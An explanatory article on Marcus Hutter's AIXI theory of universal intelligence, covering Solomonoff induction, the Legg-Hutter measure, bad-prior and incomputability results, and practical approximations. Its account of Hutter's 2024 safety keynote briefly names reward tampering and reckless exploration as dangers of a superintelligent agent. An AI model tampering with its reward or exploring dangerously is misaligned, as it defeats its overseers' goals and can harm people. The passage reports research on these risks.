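# Marcus Hutter on AIXI, universal intelligence and the safety of superintelligence

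## Who is Marcus Hutter, and where has he argued for AIXI?

Marcus Hutter (born in Munich in 1967) is a German computer scientist, a senior researcher at Google DeepMind and an honorary professor at the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra. His best-known work is AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideally intelligent agent, which he first published in 2000. The AIXI equation, which no computer can run exactly, describes an agent that considers every computable account of its world, gives simpler ones more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. Hutter argues that the definition is useful even if nobody can build the agent, because people can prove theorems about it, including some about the safety of machines far more capable than any human.

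### From particle physics to universal AI

Hutter studied physics at LMU Munich and informatics at TU Munich, according to the Australian Institute for Machine Learning in Adelaide, which hosted a seminar by him (AIML, 2025). His 1996 doctoral thesis was on quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the force that binds quarks into protons and neutrons. In 2000 he joined Jürgen Schmidhuber's group at IDSIA, an AI research institute in Manno, Switzerland, and released the first paper on AIXI that same year. He later took posts at ANU and DeepMind.

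Hutter's *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005) sets out the theory in full technical detail. *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which he wrote with David Quarel and Elliot Catt, is easier to follow, covers results from the two decades since, and has a chapter on the safety of superintelligence.

His doctoral students carried some of this into the large AI companies. Shane Legg, who developed a formal measure of machine intelligence with him, later co-founded DeepMind. Jan Leike led research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. This explains why people outside Hutter's area of mathematics still argue about the theory, though it isn't evidence that the theory is right.

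The wider public may know him better for the Hutter Prize for Lossless Compression of Human Knowledge, a contest he launched in 2006 with €50,000 in prize money. Contestants compress a fixed file of Wikipedia text as far as they can. A program must be able to restore the file exactly, and the size of that program counts towards the total. In 2020 Hutter raised the fund to €500,000 and moved the contest to a larger file of one gigabyte. A winner receives a share of the fund in proportion to the improvement on the previous record.

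The reasoning behind the prize, as the Lex Fridman Podcast introduced it, is that compressing well is closely related to intelligence. Good compression depends on good prediction. If a program predicts each next letter of a text and gives the correct letter a probability *p*, a good code can store that letter in about log₂(1/*p*) bits, which is one bit for a probability of 1/2 and ten bits for 1/1,024. Better predictions therefore produce a shorter file. Predicting the next word of an encyclopedia article well takes some grasp of grammar and, past a certain point, of the article's subject. The contest tests only half of what Hutter means by intelligence, though, because a compressor has to predict but never has to act.

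### Interviews and talks, 2020 to 2025

Hutter has made his case to general listeners less often than his reputation might suggest. Four occasions stand out.

The earliest, and the easiest introduction, is his conversation with the podcaster and AI researcher Lex Fridman, released on 26 February 2020. The notes to episode *#75* of the Lex Fridman Podcast present AIXI as a mathematical approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI) and list its main components as Kolmogorov complexity, Solomonoff induction and reinforcement learning. They also point listeners to the compression prize and Hutter's first book.

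The most technical is the 10 May 2024 episode of Cartesian Cafe (2024), a podcast by Timothy Nguyen. It runs for nearly three hours, and Hutter and Nguyen reach the explicit formula for AIXI only after two and a quarter hours, just after the intelligence measure. They spend the remaining time on topics that popular accounts tend to skip, including rival agents. One of these acts on optimistic assumptions, and another picks a hypothesis at random, according to its probability, and acts as if it were true (Thompson sampling).

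They then turn to worlds with several agents, where the grain of truth problem arises. An agent can learn to predict another agent only if the other's behaviour is among the hypotheses it considers, and a clever agent's behaviour may well not be. The episode notes list a solution that guarantees convergence to a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent gains by changing its behaviour alone. The last technical part covers approximations that a computer can run, which work by narrowing the range of worlds the agent considers. These include large language models, so in 2024 Hutter was treating the dominant technology of the day as something his theory could accommodate.

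Later in 2024 he gave a keynote on artificial superintelligence (ASI), entitled "ASI Safety via AIXI", at the inaugural workshop on AI safety in Sydney. The recording is dated 9 December 2024, and a forum thread, *Principled discussion of ASI safety by Marcus Hutter*, has a condensed transcript. Hutter, the last speaker of the day, said he had expected the others to have covered superintelligence already, but apparently they had not. He left aside the economic and political risks of AI and discussed the dangers of a superintelligent system itself, such as tampering with its own reward or exploring recklessly, and several designs meant to avoid them. He also briefly discussed the safety of the agent, in case such systems become conscious. He said the theory was then about 25 years old and the safety work on it 10 to 15.

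The abstract for his talk at AIML in Adelaide on 12 November 2025 returns to the general theory. It lists a formal definition and measure of intelligence, results on AIXI's optimality, variants such as knowledge-seeking agents, and finally recent approximations and applications. Its boldest claim is that the theory turns every conceptual problem of AI into a purely computational one. If that is right, no further ideas about what intelligence is are needed, and the remaining task is to compute it, or approximate it, on available machines.

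There is no confirmed record of a 2024 interview with Hutter on the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk (MLST). The show's own episode list for March 2025 to August 2026 does not include one, nor does a shorter list of its episodes that has some titles from early 2024, but neither list covers all of 2024. The show did discuss AIXI in an episode of 28 August 2025, with the computer scientist Michael Timothy Bennett as the guest.

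### Why Hutter starts with a definition

In the Sydney keynote, Hutter said he came to the subject because he was dissatisfied with AI, where everyone talked about intelligent systems, even general ones, but nobody said what intelligence was. "How can you develop something if you don't know what it is technically?" he asked, according to *Principled discussion of ASI safety by Marcus Hutter*. He also paraphrased a quotation he likes, which says that although words can express anything mathematics can, much of what people say in words can't be written as equations because it is nonsense. Hutter suspects that something is wrong when someone working on a scientific or engineering subject cannot write it as an equation.

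This is hard to defend as a claim about what people can build, because trial and error can go a long way. Engineers ran steam engines for about a century before Sadi Carnot laid the groundwork for thermodynamics in 1824, and laboratories built today's language models without an agreed definition of intelligence.

The claim is much stronger if it is about what people can prove. Carnot, for comparison, worked out the greatest share of heat that any engine could turn into work. To do so, he had to define an ideal engine without friction or waste, which, like AIXI, nobody can build. A statement about every superintelligent agent of some kind, including ones that do not exist yet, also needs a definition, which experiments on present systems cannot supply. Hutter uses AIXI this way in the keynote. He said that with infinite computing power we would already have superintelligence, and that even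 Google does not have enough, but that we can study the agent mathematically in the meantime. He called it the first model of superintelligence that permits rigorous study, and possibly still the only one.

Hutter's definition of intelligence could be exact and still define the wrong thing, in which case his theorems would be true but of little interest. Their value therefore depends largely on whether his set-up, in which an agent interacts with a world and collects rewards from it, is a fair picture of intelligence.

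### The basic concepts, by way of a commute

The set-up comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies how an agent can learn to act well from rewards alone, without being shown the right action.

Every morning Ana travels to work by train or by a new bus line. She is the agent, and her choice of bus or train is her action. The buses, the traffic and everything else that responds to her choice make up the environment. After each action, the environment returns an observation, which is what she sees of the journey, and a reward, which is a number. Say the train is dull but always earns her 6, while the bus earns 10 when it is on time and 0 when it is late. Ana wants the highest total reward she can get.

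A policy is a rule that fixes her next action based on everything that has happened so far. "Always take the train" is a policy, and so is "try the bus once, and go back to the train if it is late". Which of the two is better depends on her horizon, the number of mornings she takes into account. Suppose she thinks the new bus is equally likely to be always on time or always late. If only tomorrow counts, the bus has an expected reward of 5 and the train has 6, so she should take the train. Over twenty mornings, the train gives a total of 120. Trying the bus once gives 200 if the bus is on time and 114 if it is late (nothing on the first day, then nineteen train rides). The average is 157, so she should try the bus. The longer horizon makes it worth risking a lower reward on the first morning to find out whether the bus is on time.

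The even odds were only a guess, and a real bus can behave in more than two ways. Hutter's theory therefore treats each possible environment as a program that takes in Ana's choices so far and computes what she will see next, or the odds of it. In one short program the bus is on time every day, and in a slightly longer one it is late on Mondays. Ana would need a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, to run all of these programs. The word "universal" in Hutter's titles comes from this machine. The agent's hypotheses include every environment that a program can describe, so nobody has to tell it beforehand whether it will face buses, chess or the stock market.

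Before her first ride Ana has to give each hypothesis some weight, and these starting weights are her prior. Hutter's rule is that shorter programs get more. To keep the sums easy, let there be just three hypotheses:

| Hypothesis about the bus | Prior | After a late Monday | After four punctual days more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always on time | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Late on Mondays, otherwise on time | 1/4 | 2/3 | 32/33 |
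| Late or on time with equal chance, every day | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/33 |

The later columns come from Bayes' rule. Ana multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability it gave to what happened, then rescales the weights to add up to one. On Monday the bus is late. The first hypothesis gave this a probability of zero, so its weight drops to zero permanently. The second gave it a probability of 1 and keeps its weight of 1/4, while the third gave it a probability of 1/2 and falls to 1/8. After rescaling, these weights become 2/3 and 1/3. The bus is on time from Tuesday to Friday, and each day halves the third hypothesis's weight relative to the second's. By the weekend Ana is about 97 per cent sure that Mondays are the problem, so she takes the train the next Monday and returns to the bus on Tuesday.

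In the keynote Hutter listed seven ingredients of AIXI, and Ana has already used five. Her prior includes Ockham's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, and a principle Hutter credits to Epicurus, which is to keep every explanation that still fits the evidence because the more complicated one may be true. She has also used Bayes' rule, the universal computer, and sequential decision theory, which is the planning she did over twenty mornings. The other two are Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object, and Solomonoff induction, which predicts by averaging over all programs that fit the data. These replace the three hand-picked hypotheses and convenient fractions. Decision theory alone covers how to act in a world the agent knows. Hutter says that combining it with Solomonoff induction gives the best decision-maker for a world the agent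 does not know, which to him "sounds like superintelligence".

He has become more careful about the term AGI. The notes to the Fridman interview use it, but the notes to the Cartesian Cafe episode, which the podcast page *Marcus Hutter* reproduces, add that ASI would suit AIXI better. In the Sydney keynote, Hutter said that neither term is sharply defined, but he put AGI at roughly the human level, perhaps a little above or below it in some areas, and ASI as far beyond us as we are beyond chimpanzees.

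## What do AIXI and universal intelligence say?

Ana had only three hypotheses about her bus, with weights chosen to keep the sums easy. AIXI considers every computable environment, so Hutter needs a rule that fixes all the weights in advance. He took it from Ray Solomonoff, an American mathematician who published a general theory of prediction in 1964. Solomonoff's observer only watches and predicts, and Hutter extended the theory to an observer who also acts.

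### Solomonoff's prior

Solomonoff's prior, like Ana's, combines Ockham's razor with Epicurus's principle, but it covers every program. This requires an exact measure of simplicity, and *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) uses Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string of bits x is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a chosen universal machine U print x. A trillion zeros have low complexity because a short loop prints them, while a trillion coin flips almost certainly have no description much shorter than the flips themselves. K depends on the choice of U, but any universal machine can imitate any other with the help of a translating program, or compiler. Switching machines therefore changes K by at most a constant, the length of a compiler, whatever the string.

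Solomonoff's prior gives a program of length ℓ the weight 2^(−ℓ). A ten-bit program gets 1/1,024, and each further bit halves the weight. The prior probability of a string is the sum of the weights of all programs whose output begins with it. This is also the chance that U prints the string when its input is a series of coin flips. To predict the next bit, the observer compares the prior probabilities of the two possible continuations.

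If the data come from a 1,000-bit program, the observer makes at most 1,000 mistakes, however long the sequence gets. A program of K bits that generates the data contributes 2^(−K) to the prior probability of the true sequence, so that probability never falls below 2^(−K). The same probability is also the product of the probabilities that the observer gave to each bit in turn. Whenever the observer bets on the wrong bit, it gave the right one a probability of at most 1/2, so the product falls by at least half. This can happen at most K times.

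Hutter states the bound in terms of squared errors, where the error is the gap between 1 and the probability given to the true bit. Summed over all time, the squared errors total at most (ln 2)/2 × K, or about 0.35K. A similar bound holds when the source is itself random, if a program can compute its probabilities. An infinite sum of squares can stay finite only if the errors shrink towards zero, so the observer's probabilities converge to the true ones. Hutter concludes that, leaving aside the computation required, prediction is a solved problem. The theorem supports this conclusion, but the guarantee is loose for a complicated world. If the shortest program for that world has a billion bits, the bound allows a billion mistakes.

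### The AIXI formula

In Hutter's extension, each program q takes in the agent's actions and puts out observations and rewards. At step k the agent has a history of actions a, observations o and rewards r, and it plans as far as step m. AIXI's next action is

```
aₖ = argmax(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) max(aₖ₊₁) Σ(oₖ₊₁rₖ₊₁) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) (rₖ + … + rₘ) · Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))
```

The brackets after each operator show what it ranges over. The last sum covers every program q that makes U turn the actions a₁…aₘ into exactly the observations and rewards o₁r₁…oₘrₘ. It is easiest to read the formula from right to left:

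- **Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))** is the weight of one possible course of events, made up of the actual history and an imagined future. A program that fails to reproduce the history drops out, and this is how AIXI learns.
- **(rₖ + … + rₘ)** is the total reward in that imagined future.
- **Each Σ(or)** averages over what the environment might return, because the agent doesn't control this.
- **Each max(a)** picks the best action at a later step, given what the agent will have seen by then.
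- **argmax(aₖ)** returns the action that leads to the highest value, which AIXI then takes.

The sums and maxima alternate because the agent can choose its later actions after seeing the results of earlier ones. A plan can therefore include trying an action to learn what it does. AIXI explores only when doing so raises the expected total reward, and it has no separate curiosity or rule for exploring.

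Suppose only two programs fit the history, A with 3 bits and B with 5. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, which normalise to 0.8 and 0.2. A safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. A risky action gives 0 if A is right and 1 if B is right, so trying it once reveals which program is right. With m steps left, always taking the safe action yields 0.5m. If AIXI tries the risky action first, it has a 0.8 chance of getting 0 on that step and 0.5 on each of the other m − 1, and a 0.2 chance of getting 1 on every step. The expected total is 0.8 × 0.5(m − 1) + 0.2m = 0.6m − 0.4.

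| Steps left (m) | Always safe | Try the risky action first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| 100 | 50.0 | 59.6 |

AIXI tries the risky action only when its horizon m exceeds 4. This threshold is 2 raised to the difference in length between the two programs, so each extra bit in B doubles it. Infinitely many programs fit any real history, but their lengths still determine whether AIXI tries the risky action.

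### Legg and Hutter's measure

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a scale that would apply to any agent, from a simple program to a superintelligence. They collected experts' definitions of intelligence and distilled them into an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula translates this phrase:

```
Υ(π) = Σ(μ) 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)
```

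Here π is the agent's policy and μ ranges over all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ, and Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

They give a reason for each part. They use rewards to set the goal because a tester can reward a dog or an arbitrary machine but can't explain a task to it in words. They restrict the environments to computable ones because a computer could not test an agent in any others, and they know of no physical law that breaks the restriction. The weights have to be unequal because nobody can spread equal weight over infinitely many environments. They give simple environments more weight because people already treat Ockham's razor as part of intelligence. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, an intelligent person answers 10, although the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the four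 numbers equally well and gives 58 next.

The measure is an average because a sensible choice can still turn out badly. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each. A player who says yes gets the note. After twelve rounds any intelligent player has learned to say yes, but the questioner will shoot anyone who says it in the thirteenth. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive. Averaged over all environments, the intelligent player's strategy still does better.

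Some rankings are easy to work out. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low, because chess is only one environment and not an especially simple one. A crude learner that records which action paid off after which observation scores higher. A longer memory and planning two steps ahead would each raise its score. Legg and Hutter don't know where humans would rank, but suggest that the human score might be unimpressive because so much of the brain is specialised for human senses.

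*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to performance in many environments but rejects Ockham's razor as a motivation for the formula. The number puzzle is weak support for the razor, since it shows which answers examiners count as correct, not what the world is like. A better argument is that infinitely many weights with a finite sum must shrink towards zero, so nearly all very complex environments must get very little weight. But this doesn't justify halving the weight with each extra bit, or any particular choice of U.

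AIXI has the highest possible Υ if the agent and the measure use the same universal machine and treat future rewards in the same way. AIXI maximises expected reward averaged over all computable environments, with more weight on the simpler ones, and Υ scores agents by the same average. AIXI need not be the best agent in any particular environment, and Deep Blue might well beat an AIXI that had never seen a chessboard. Legg and Hutter say they derived the measure from an ordering of agents that Hutter had built to match AIXI's equations. AIXI's status as the most intelligent agent therefore follows from the definitions of AIXI and Υ, and is not independent evidence for either.

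Independent evidence would be a proof that AIXI eventually acts as well as an agent that knew its environment from the start. Hutter's main claim in 2003 was that "we expect AIXI to be universally optimal", though he already knew that no acting agent could have a guarantee as strong as the one for prediction. In some worlds the first action leads to either permanent reward or permanent misery, and nothing the agent learns afterwards can change that.

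### What a bad universal machine does

Twelve years later Hutter co-wrote the most damaging paper about that claim, *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015), which describes its results as "entirely negative". The paper examines the choice of U. This choice matters little for prediction, where a different machine adds at most a constant number of mistakes, because the true data arrive whatever the observer guesses. But an agent sees only the results of its own actions, so it may never correct a mistaken belief about an action it hasn't tried. In the example above, with a machine on which B takes 15 bits instead of 5, AIXI would not try the risky action unless it had more than 4,096 steps left.

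Leike and Hutter go further with what they call a dogmatic prior. For any computable policy, sensible or not, they construct a machine that gives most of the weight to one peculiar environment. This environment behaves just like the ordinary mixture of all environments as long as the agent follows the policy. After the first deviation, every reward is 0. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the peculiar environment has about 99 per cent of the weight. Any deviation then has an expected value below 0.01, so AIXI follows the policy as long as it expects more than that from doing so. Experience doesn't change this, because while the agent follows the policy, the peculiar environment predicts the same observations as the ordinary mixture and so keeps its weight.

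The policy might be to predict every third bit of a sequence correctly and get the others wrong. AIXI with this dogmatic prior would be right a third of the time, while tossing a coin would be right half the time. Given a row of slot machines with unknown payouts, AIXI with a dogmatic prior can stay for ever at any machine that pays something. Legg and Hutter had said in 2007 that AIXI provably converges to optimal performance on such problems. Leike and Hutter also construct an indifference prior, under which nothing AIXI does within a fixed lifetime affects its expected reward, so every policy counts as optimal. The thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a "Gödel prior", which keeps AIXItl, a computable variant of AIXI, from acting at all.

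The intelligence scores depend on the machine too. An AIXI built on a bad machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on a measure that uses an ordinary machine. Conversely, for any AIXI there is a measure on which it scores almost 0 while some other agent scores almost 1. For every computable policy, including "do nothing", there is a machine under which that policy scores almost as high as the most intelligent agent.

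Hutter had also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter show that every policy is Pareto optimal, because for each one there is some computable environment that rewards its choices and punishes a rival's. They conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence that depends on the choice of U. In his first paper, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, Hutter had made the stronger claim that the theory was "parameterless".

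### Can a better machine or more exploration fix it?

An obvious objection is that nobody would choose such a machine. The machine behind the indifference prior, for instance, has no program shorter than the agent's lifetime and must be rebuilt if that lifetime changes. Legg and Hutter had already conceded in 2007 that changing the machine can change the ranking of agents, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines.

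It is hard to define which machines are natural. Markus Müller tried to rank universal machines by how easily they simulate one another, but found that the probabilities he needed do not exist. Leike and Hutter consider accepting only machines with short compilers to and from a reference machine, but this still requires choosing the reference. Their figures also suggest that the test would be a weak filter. With the 99 per cent prior described above, the dogmatic machine needs at most seven extra bits to imitate the ordinary one, and the compiler in the other direction can also be fairly short if the policy is simple.

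Another remedy is to make the agent explore more than its prior recommends. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) suggests Thompson sampling for this. Leike and Hutter discuss BayesExp, an agent designed by Tor Lattimore, whose average shortfall from the best possible value tends to zero in every computable environment, whichever universal machine defines its prior. But BayesExp must sometimes take actions that it expects to be extremely dangerous or to lose a great deal of reward. It can also satisfy the guarantee by falling into a trap, because once it cannot escape, even a very low reward is the best available. And by Legg and Hutter's measure, Υ, an agent that explores more than AIXI is less intelligent than AIXI, so anyone who prefers such an agent is judging agents by more than Υ.

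Some results hold for every universal machine, including that AIXI learns to predict the results of its own policy correctly. But Hutter's own later work doesn't support calling AIXI "the most intelligent agent possible" without naming the machine.

### Chollet's rival definition

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, objects to what Legg and Hutter measure. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that skill is the product of intelligence, not intelligence itself, because developers can increase a system's skill with built-in knowledge or unlimited training data. The program OpenAI Five played the equivalent of 45,000 years of the video game Dota 2 and beat top players, but within days of its public release, weaker players had found reliable ways to beat it.

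He defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how well a system turns what it already knows and what it experiences into skill at new tasks. Leaving out the averaging, each task contributes

```
value of the task × skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)
```

Chollet uses Kolmogorov complexity to define the last three quantities as fractions of the information in the shortest adequate solution. Priors are the part the system starts with. Experience is the relevant new information it receives while learning. Generalisation difficulty is the part supplied by neither the initial system nor the shortest program that performed perfectly in training.

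Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.5, and both start with priors of 0.1. If one needs 0.4 of experience and the other 0.9, their ratios of difficulty to priors plus experience are 0.5/0.5 = 1 and 0.5/1 = 0.5. The first system is twice as intelligent on this task, although an observer who saw only their final performance couldn't tell them apart.

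The Legg-Hutter measure takes some account of this because, as Legg and Hutter point out, a slow learner loses reward while it is learning, which lowers its score. But the measure subtracts nothing for what an agent knew at the start. Leike and Hutter prove that a computable agent can come as close as one likes to AIXI's score by storing AIXI's first actions in a long enough table. This table is nearly as intelligent as AIXI by Legg and Hutter's standard, and they accept that an agent that succeeds almost everywhere is intelligent, even if it is a gigantic look-up table. Chollet's standard would give it hardly any intelligence, because the answers were there from the beginning.

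Which standard is better depends on the purpose. Υ is better suited to Hutter's questions about superintelligence, because what a machine could do to the world depends on how well it performs, regardless of how it acquired that ability. Chollet's ratio is more informative about how a system will cope with a task that its builders never foresaw.

Chollet's explicit complaint about Legg and Hutter is instead that they measure all agents on one absolute scale. He thinks intelligence exists only relative to a range of tasks. A very fit person can climb mountains and swim lakes but would die almost anywhere else in the universe, and Chollet thinks the human mind is specialised in the same way. For example, people are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but they do worse than one of the simplest rules of thumb when asked for the longest route. He therefore proposes measuring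 AI against human intelligence on tasks that matter to humans.

Leike and Hutter's results strengthen this complaint. If every version of Υ depends on a choice of machine, the scale was never absolute. Chollet at least makes his choice explicit, through the value he assigns to each task. His definition is no easier to apply exactly, since his formula also uses Kolmogorov complexity, which is incomputable.

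Chollet doesn't present his definition as the only correct one. The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) treats efficient learning as one manifestation of intelligence but questions whether the intuitive notion reduces to it. The definition is also broader than the test Chollet built on it, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). In the original version, each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker has three attempts to work out the rule and draw the right output for a new grid. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a benchmark built so tightly around one class of puzzle may measure aptitude for those puzzles instead of general intelligence.

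## Do incomputability and the lack of a body defeat AIXI?

Chollet's formula and Legg and Hutter's measure both use Kolmogorov complexity, which no program can calculate. This is an inconvenience for a definition, but it seems to make an agent unworkable, because the agent can't act until it finishes its calculation.

### Why no program can run AIXI

To choose an action, AIXI needs the total weight of all programs that reproduce its history. A computer could start every program, give each a share of its time, and add 2^(−ℓ) to the total whenever a program of ℓ bits reproduces the history. But a 20-bit program that has printed nothing after a trillion steps may still print the correct history tomorrow, which would add about a millionth to the total, or it may run forever. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can tell whether a program will ever finish (the halting problem).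 The running total never falls, but nobody can tell how much further it will rise. Hutter made the same point about Kolmogorov complexity on the Lex Fridman Podcast. A search through all programs finds the shortest one after a finite time, but the searcher can't know this has happened, because a shorter, slower program may still be running.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, prove that no program can compute AIXI's actions, whichever universal machine defines the weights. If a program could, an environment could run the same program, give reward 0 as long as the agent does what the program computes, and give reward 1 at every step after the first deviation. This environment is computable, so AIXI gives it some positive weight w from the start, and the weight never falls because the environment's predictions are always correct. As AIXI learns what reward its own policy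 brings, its estimate of its future reward sinks towards 0. Once the estimate drops below w, deviating looks better, since it is worth at least w. AIXI would then have to deviate from its own policy, which is a contradiction.

Incomputability comes in degrees, though. Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal agent should at least be limit computable, meaning that some program keeps revising its answer and eventually settles on the right one, although the user cannot tell when it has settled. They write that an ideal that fails this test would be "useless to guide practical research".

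AIXI as Hutter first defined it is not limit computable, at least on some universal machines. One cause is that when two actions have exactly the same value, ever finer estimates may keep switching which one is ahead. The other is that the original formula for an infinite horizon counts only rewards in futures that never end, so the agent prefers a tiny reward in an endless world to a large one just before the world ends. Leike and Hutter make the agent limit computable by letting it take any action whose value is within a small margin of the best and by counting every reward it receives.

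AIXI still isn't computable. On a suitably chosen machine, even an agent that always comes within 1/9 of the best value would solve the halting problem. The machine gives much of the weight to an environment that shows the agent the number of a program and offers two actions. One gives a reward of 1/2 forever. The other gives a reward of 1 forever if the program halts, and otherwise the environment ends. The agent's choice reveals whether the program halts, so no computer can reliably make that choice.

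### Hutter's reply: a gold standard

Hutter accepts all this. On the Lex Fridman Podcast he called AIXI "completely useless from a practical point of view" and said that it takes infinite time to produce one action while the world carries on. He values it as a gold standard, a term he had used in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009). He compares it to John von Neumann's minimax rule for chess, which looks ahead to the end of the game and assumes the best reply at every move. No computer can search that far, but programmers built strong chess programs by cutting the search short and estimating the rest. Hutter adds that physicists and biologists don't build the computing resources a calculation needs into their theories. He grants that a definition of intelligence that included limited resources would be more useful, but says nobody has found one that is even halfway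 satisfactory.

The comparison with chess is too favorable to AIXI. Chess is finite, so minimax would give the exact answer with enough time, and programmers can check their shortcuts against solved endgames. They have no general way to check approximations of AIXI against exact answers.

According to *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026), the philosopher Tom Sterkenburg found in 2018 that no computable approximation of Solomonoff induction can have any of its optimality properties. A universal predictor can't meet the two goals of being computable and learning every computable pattern, a conflict that *Solomonoff induction* (2026) traces to Hilary Putnam's critique of Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic. For any computable predictor, a program can produce a sequence in which each bit is the one the predictor considers less likely, so the predictor gets every bit wrong.

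So an approximation cannot be nearly as good as AIXI in every computable world. Whether AIXI is a useful standard depends on the worlds where an approximation can come close to it.

### From AIXItl to Pacman

Hutter's own approximation of AIXI, AIXItl, considers every program of up to *l* bits, runs each for up to *t* steps per cycle, and follows the one for which it can prove the highest value. There are about 2^l such programs, so each action takes on the order of t × 2^l steps. If *l* is only 100 bits, about the length of a twelve-letter word in a text file, a machine that performs a billion billion steps a second would need some 40,000 years to run every program for one step. Hutter said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that AIXItl is "way beyond any resources anybody will ever have".

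Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, gave up far more and got an agent that runs on an ordinary workstation. Hutter was one of them. They replaced each half of AIXI with something cheaper:

- **Learning.** The agent averages over prediction trees instead of all programs. A tree predicts the next bit from the most recent ones, at most 32 to 96 of them depending on the game. Smaller trees get more weight, as shorter programs do in AIXI.
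- **Planning.** Instead of working through all possible futures, the agent samples between 250 and 25,000 of them per action, depending on the game, and spends most of its samples on the promising ones.

The same agent learned nine small games without knowing their rules. In Tiger, for example, it faces two doors, one hiding gold (a reward of 10) and the other a tiger (−100). It can listen first, which gives a reward of −1 and correctly identifies the tiger's door 85 per cent of the time. In Extended Tiger it must listen while seated and then stand up before it can open a door, and the gold gives a reward of 30. The table shows the average reward per step on some of the games for this agent and for a simpler planner, which judges each action by playing at random afterwards.

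| Game | Steps of experience | Search time per action | Average reward | With the simpler planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 25,000 | 10.6 s | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 12.6 s | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| Noughts and crosses | 500,000 | 4.1 s | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 2.5 s | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Kuhn poker (three cards) | 5,000,000 | 0.1 s | 0.06 | 0.06 |

These scores are at or near the optimum. For example, the best possible average in Kuhn poker against a perfect opponent is 1/18, or about 0.056. The agent also matched or beat two other learning programs, U-Tree and Active-LZ, wherever Veness and colleagues could compare them. However, most of the games barely test planning, as the last two columns show, and the opponent at noughts and crosses moved at random.

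The hardest game was a version of Pacman with about 10^60 possible states. The agent perceived only nearby walls, ghosts in its line of sight and hints of food. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill.

This agent is fair evidence that AIXI can guide the design of a working program, but weaker evidence that AIXI was needed. Hutter says the planning method came from computer Go, where researchers had developed it in 2006. Hutter describes exploration as "directly baked in" to AIXI, but the agent could not plan far enough ahead for exploration to be worthwhile, so Veness and colleagues made it take random actions while it learned. They also write that it would be unrealistic to expect the agent to handle real images or sound, which short trees predict badly.

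### Do language models approximate Solomonoff induction?

A neural network can represent far richer patterns than those trees. In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues trained networks to imitate Solomonoff induction by having them predict the output of randomly generated programs run on universal Turing machines. Solomonoff's prior is the distribution of a universal machine's output on random input, so a network that predicts this output as well as possible predicts by that prior. They conclude that networks can learn universal prediction strategies from such data. But the training programs have to stop at some point, so the networks learn from a time-limited version of the prior, and Putnam's argument still applies to whatever they learn.

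Language models are instead trained to give the next token of human text a high probability, which amounts to compressing the text. Hutter pointed out in 2020 that language researchers already ranked their systems by a measure that is essentially compressed length. This makes the comparison with Solomonoff natural, and *Solomonoff induction* cites six papers from 2024 and 2025 that use his theory to help explain deep learning. The chapter itself expresses doubt that the theory is a suitable ideal for machine learning, where a basic lesson is that no learning method is universal.

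The comparison holds for the training objective but not for the prior. Which strings count as simple for a language model depends on its human-written training text, whereas for AIXI this depends on the choice of universal machine U. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* proposes an ideal learner that is uncertain about the universal distribution itself and learns it from data, but this learner is as incomputable as Solomonoff's. Researchers are still studying how robust the trained networks are, which is the subject of *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026).

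AIXI forecasts the consequences of its possible actions and chooses among them, so even a perfect predictor would be only half of AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, which Hutter wrote with Alexander Meulemans and others at Google, notes that developers usually turn a language model into an agent by reinforcing whatever worked in the past. The agent starts from the predictive model but doesn't use it to plan as AIXI would.

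### Does intelligence need a physical body?

People who say that AIXI lacks a body may mean either of two things. The first is that creatures learn concepts such as "heavy" or "behind" by moving and sensing, so a system without a body can't be generally intelligent.

When asked on the Lex Fridman Podcast whether AGI needs a body, Hutter answered "yes and no". He doesn't think it requires a robot in the real world, and says people who demand one confuse the body with the mind. But he thinks the most promising approach is an agent that acts in some environment, perhaps a simulated three-dimensional one. An agent that had never experienced even a virtual space would probably struggle to understand people who talk about stacked objects or moving cars. He suspects that a simulated room could even be harmful for an agent that only proves theorems.

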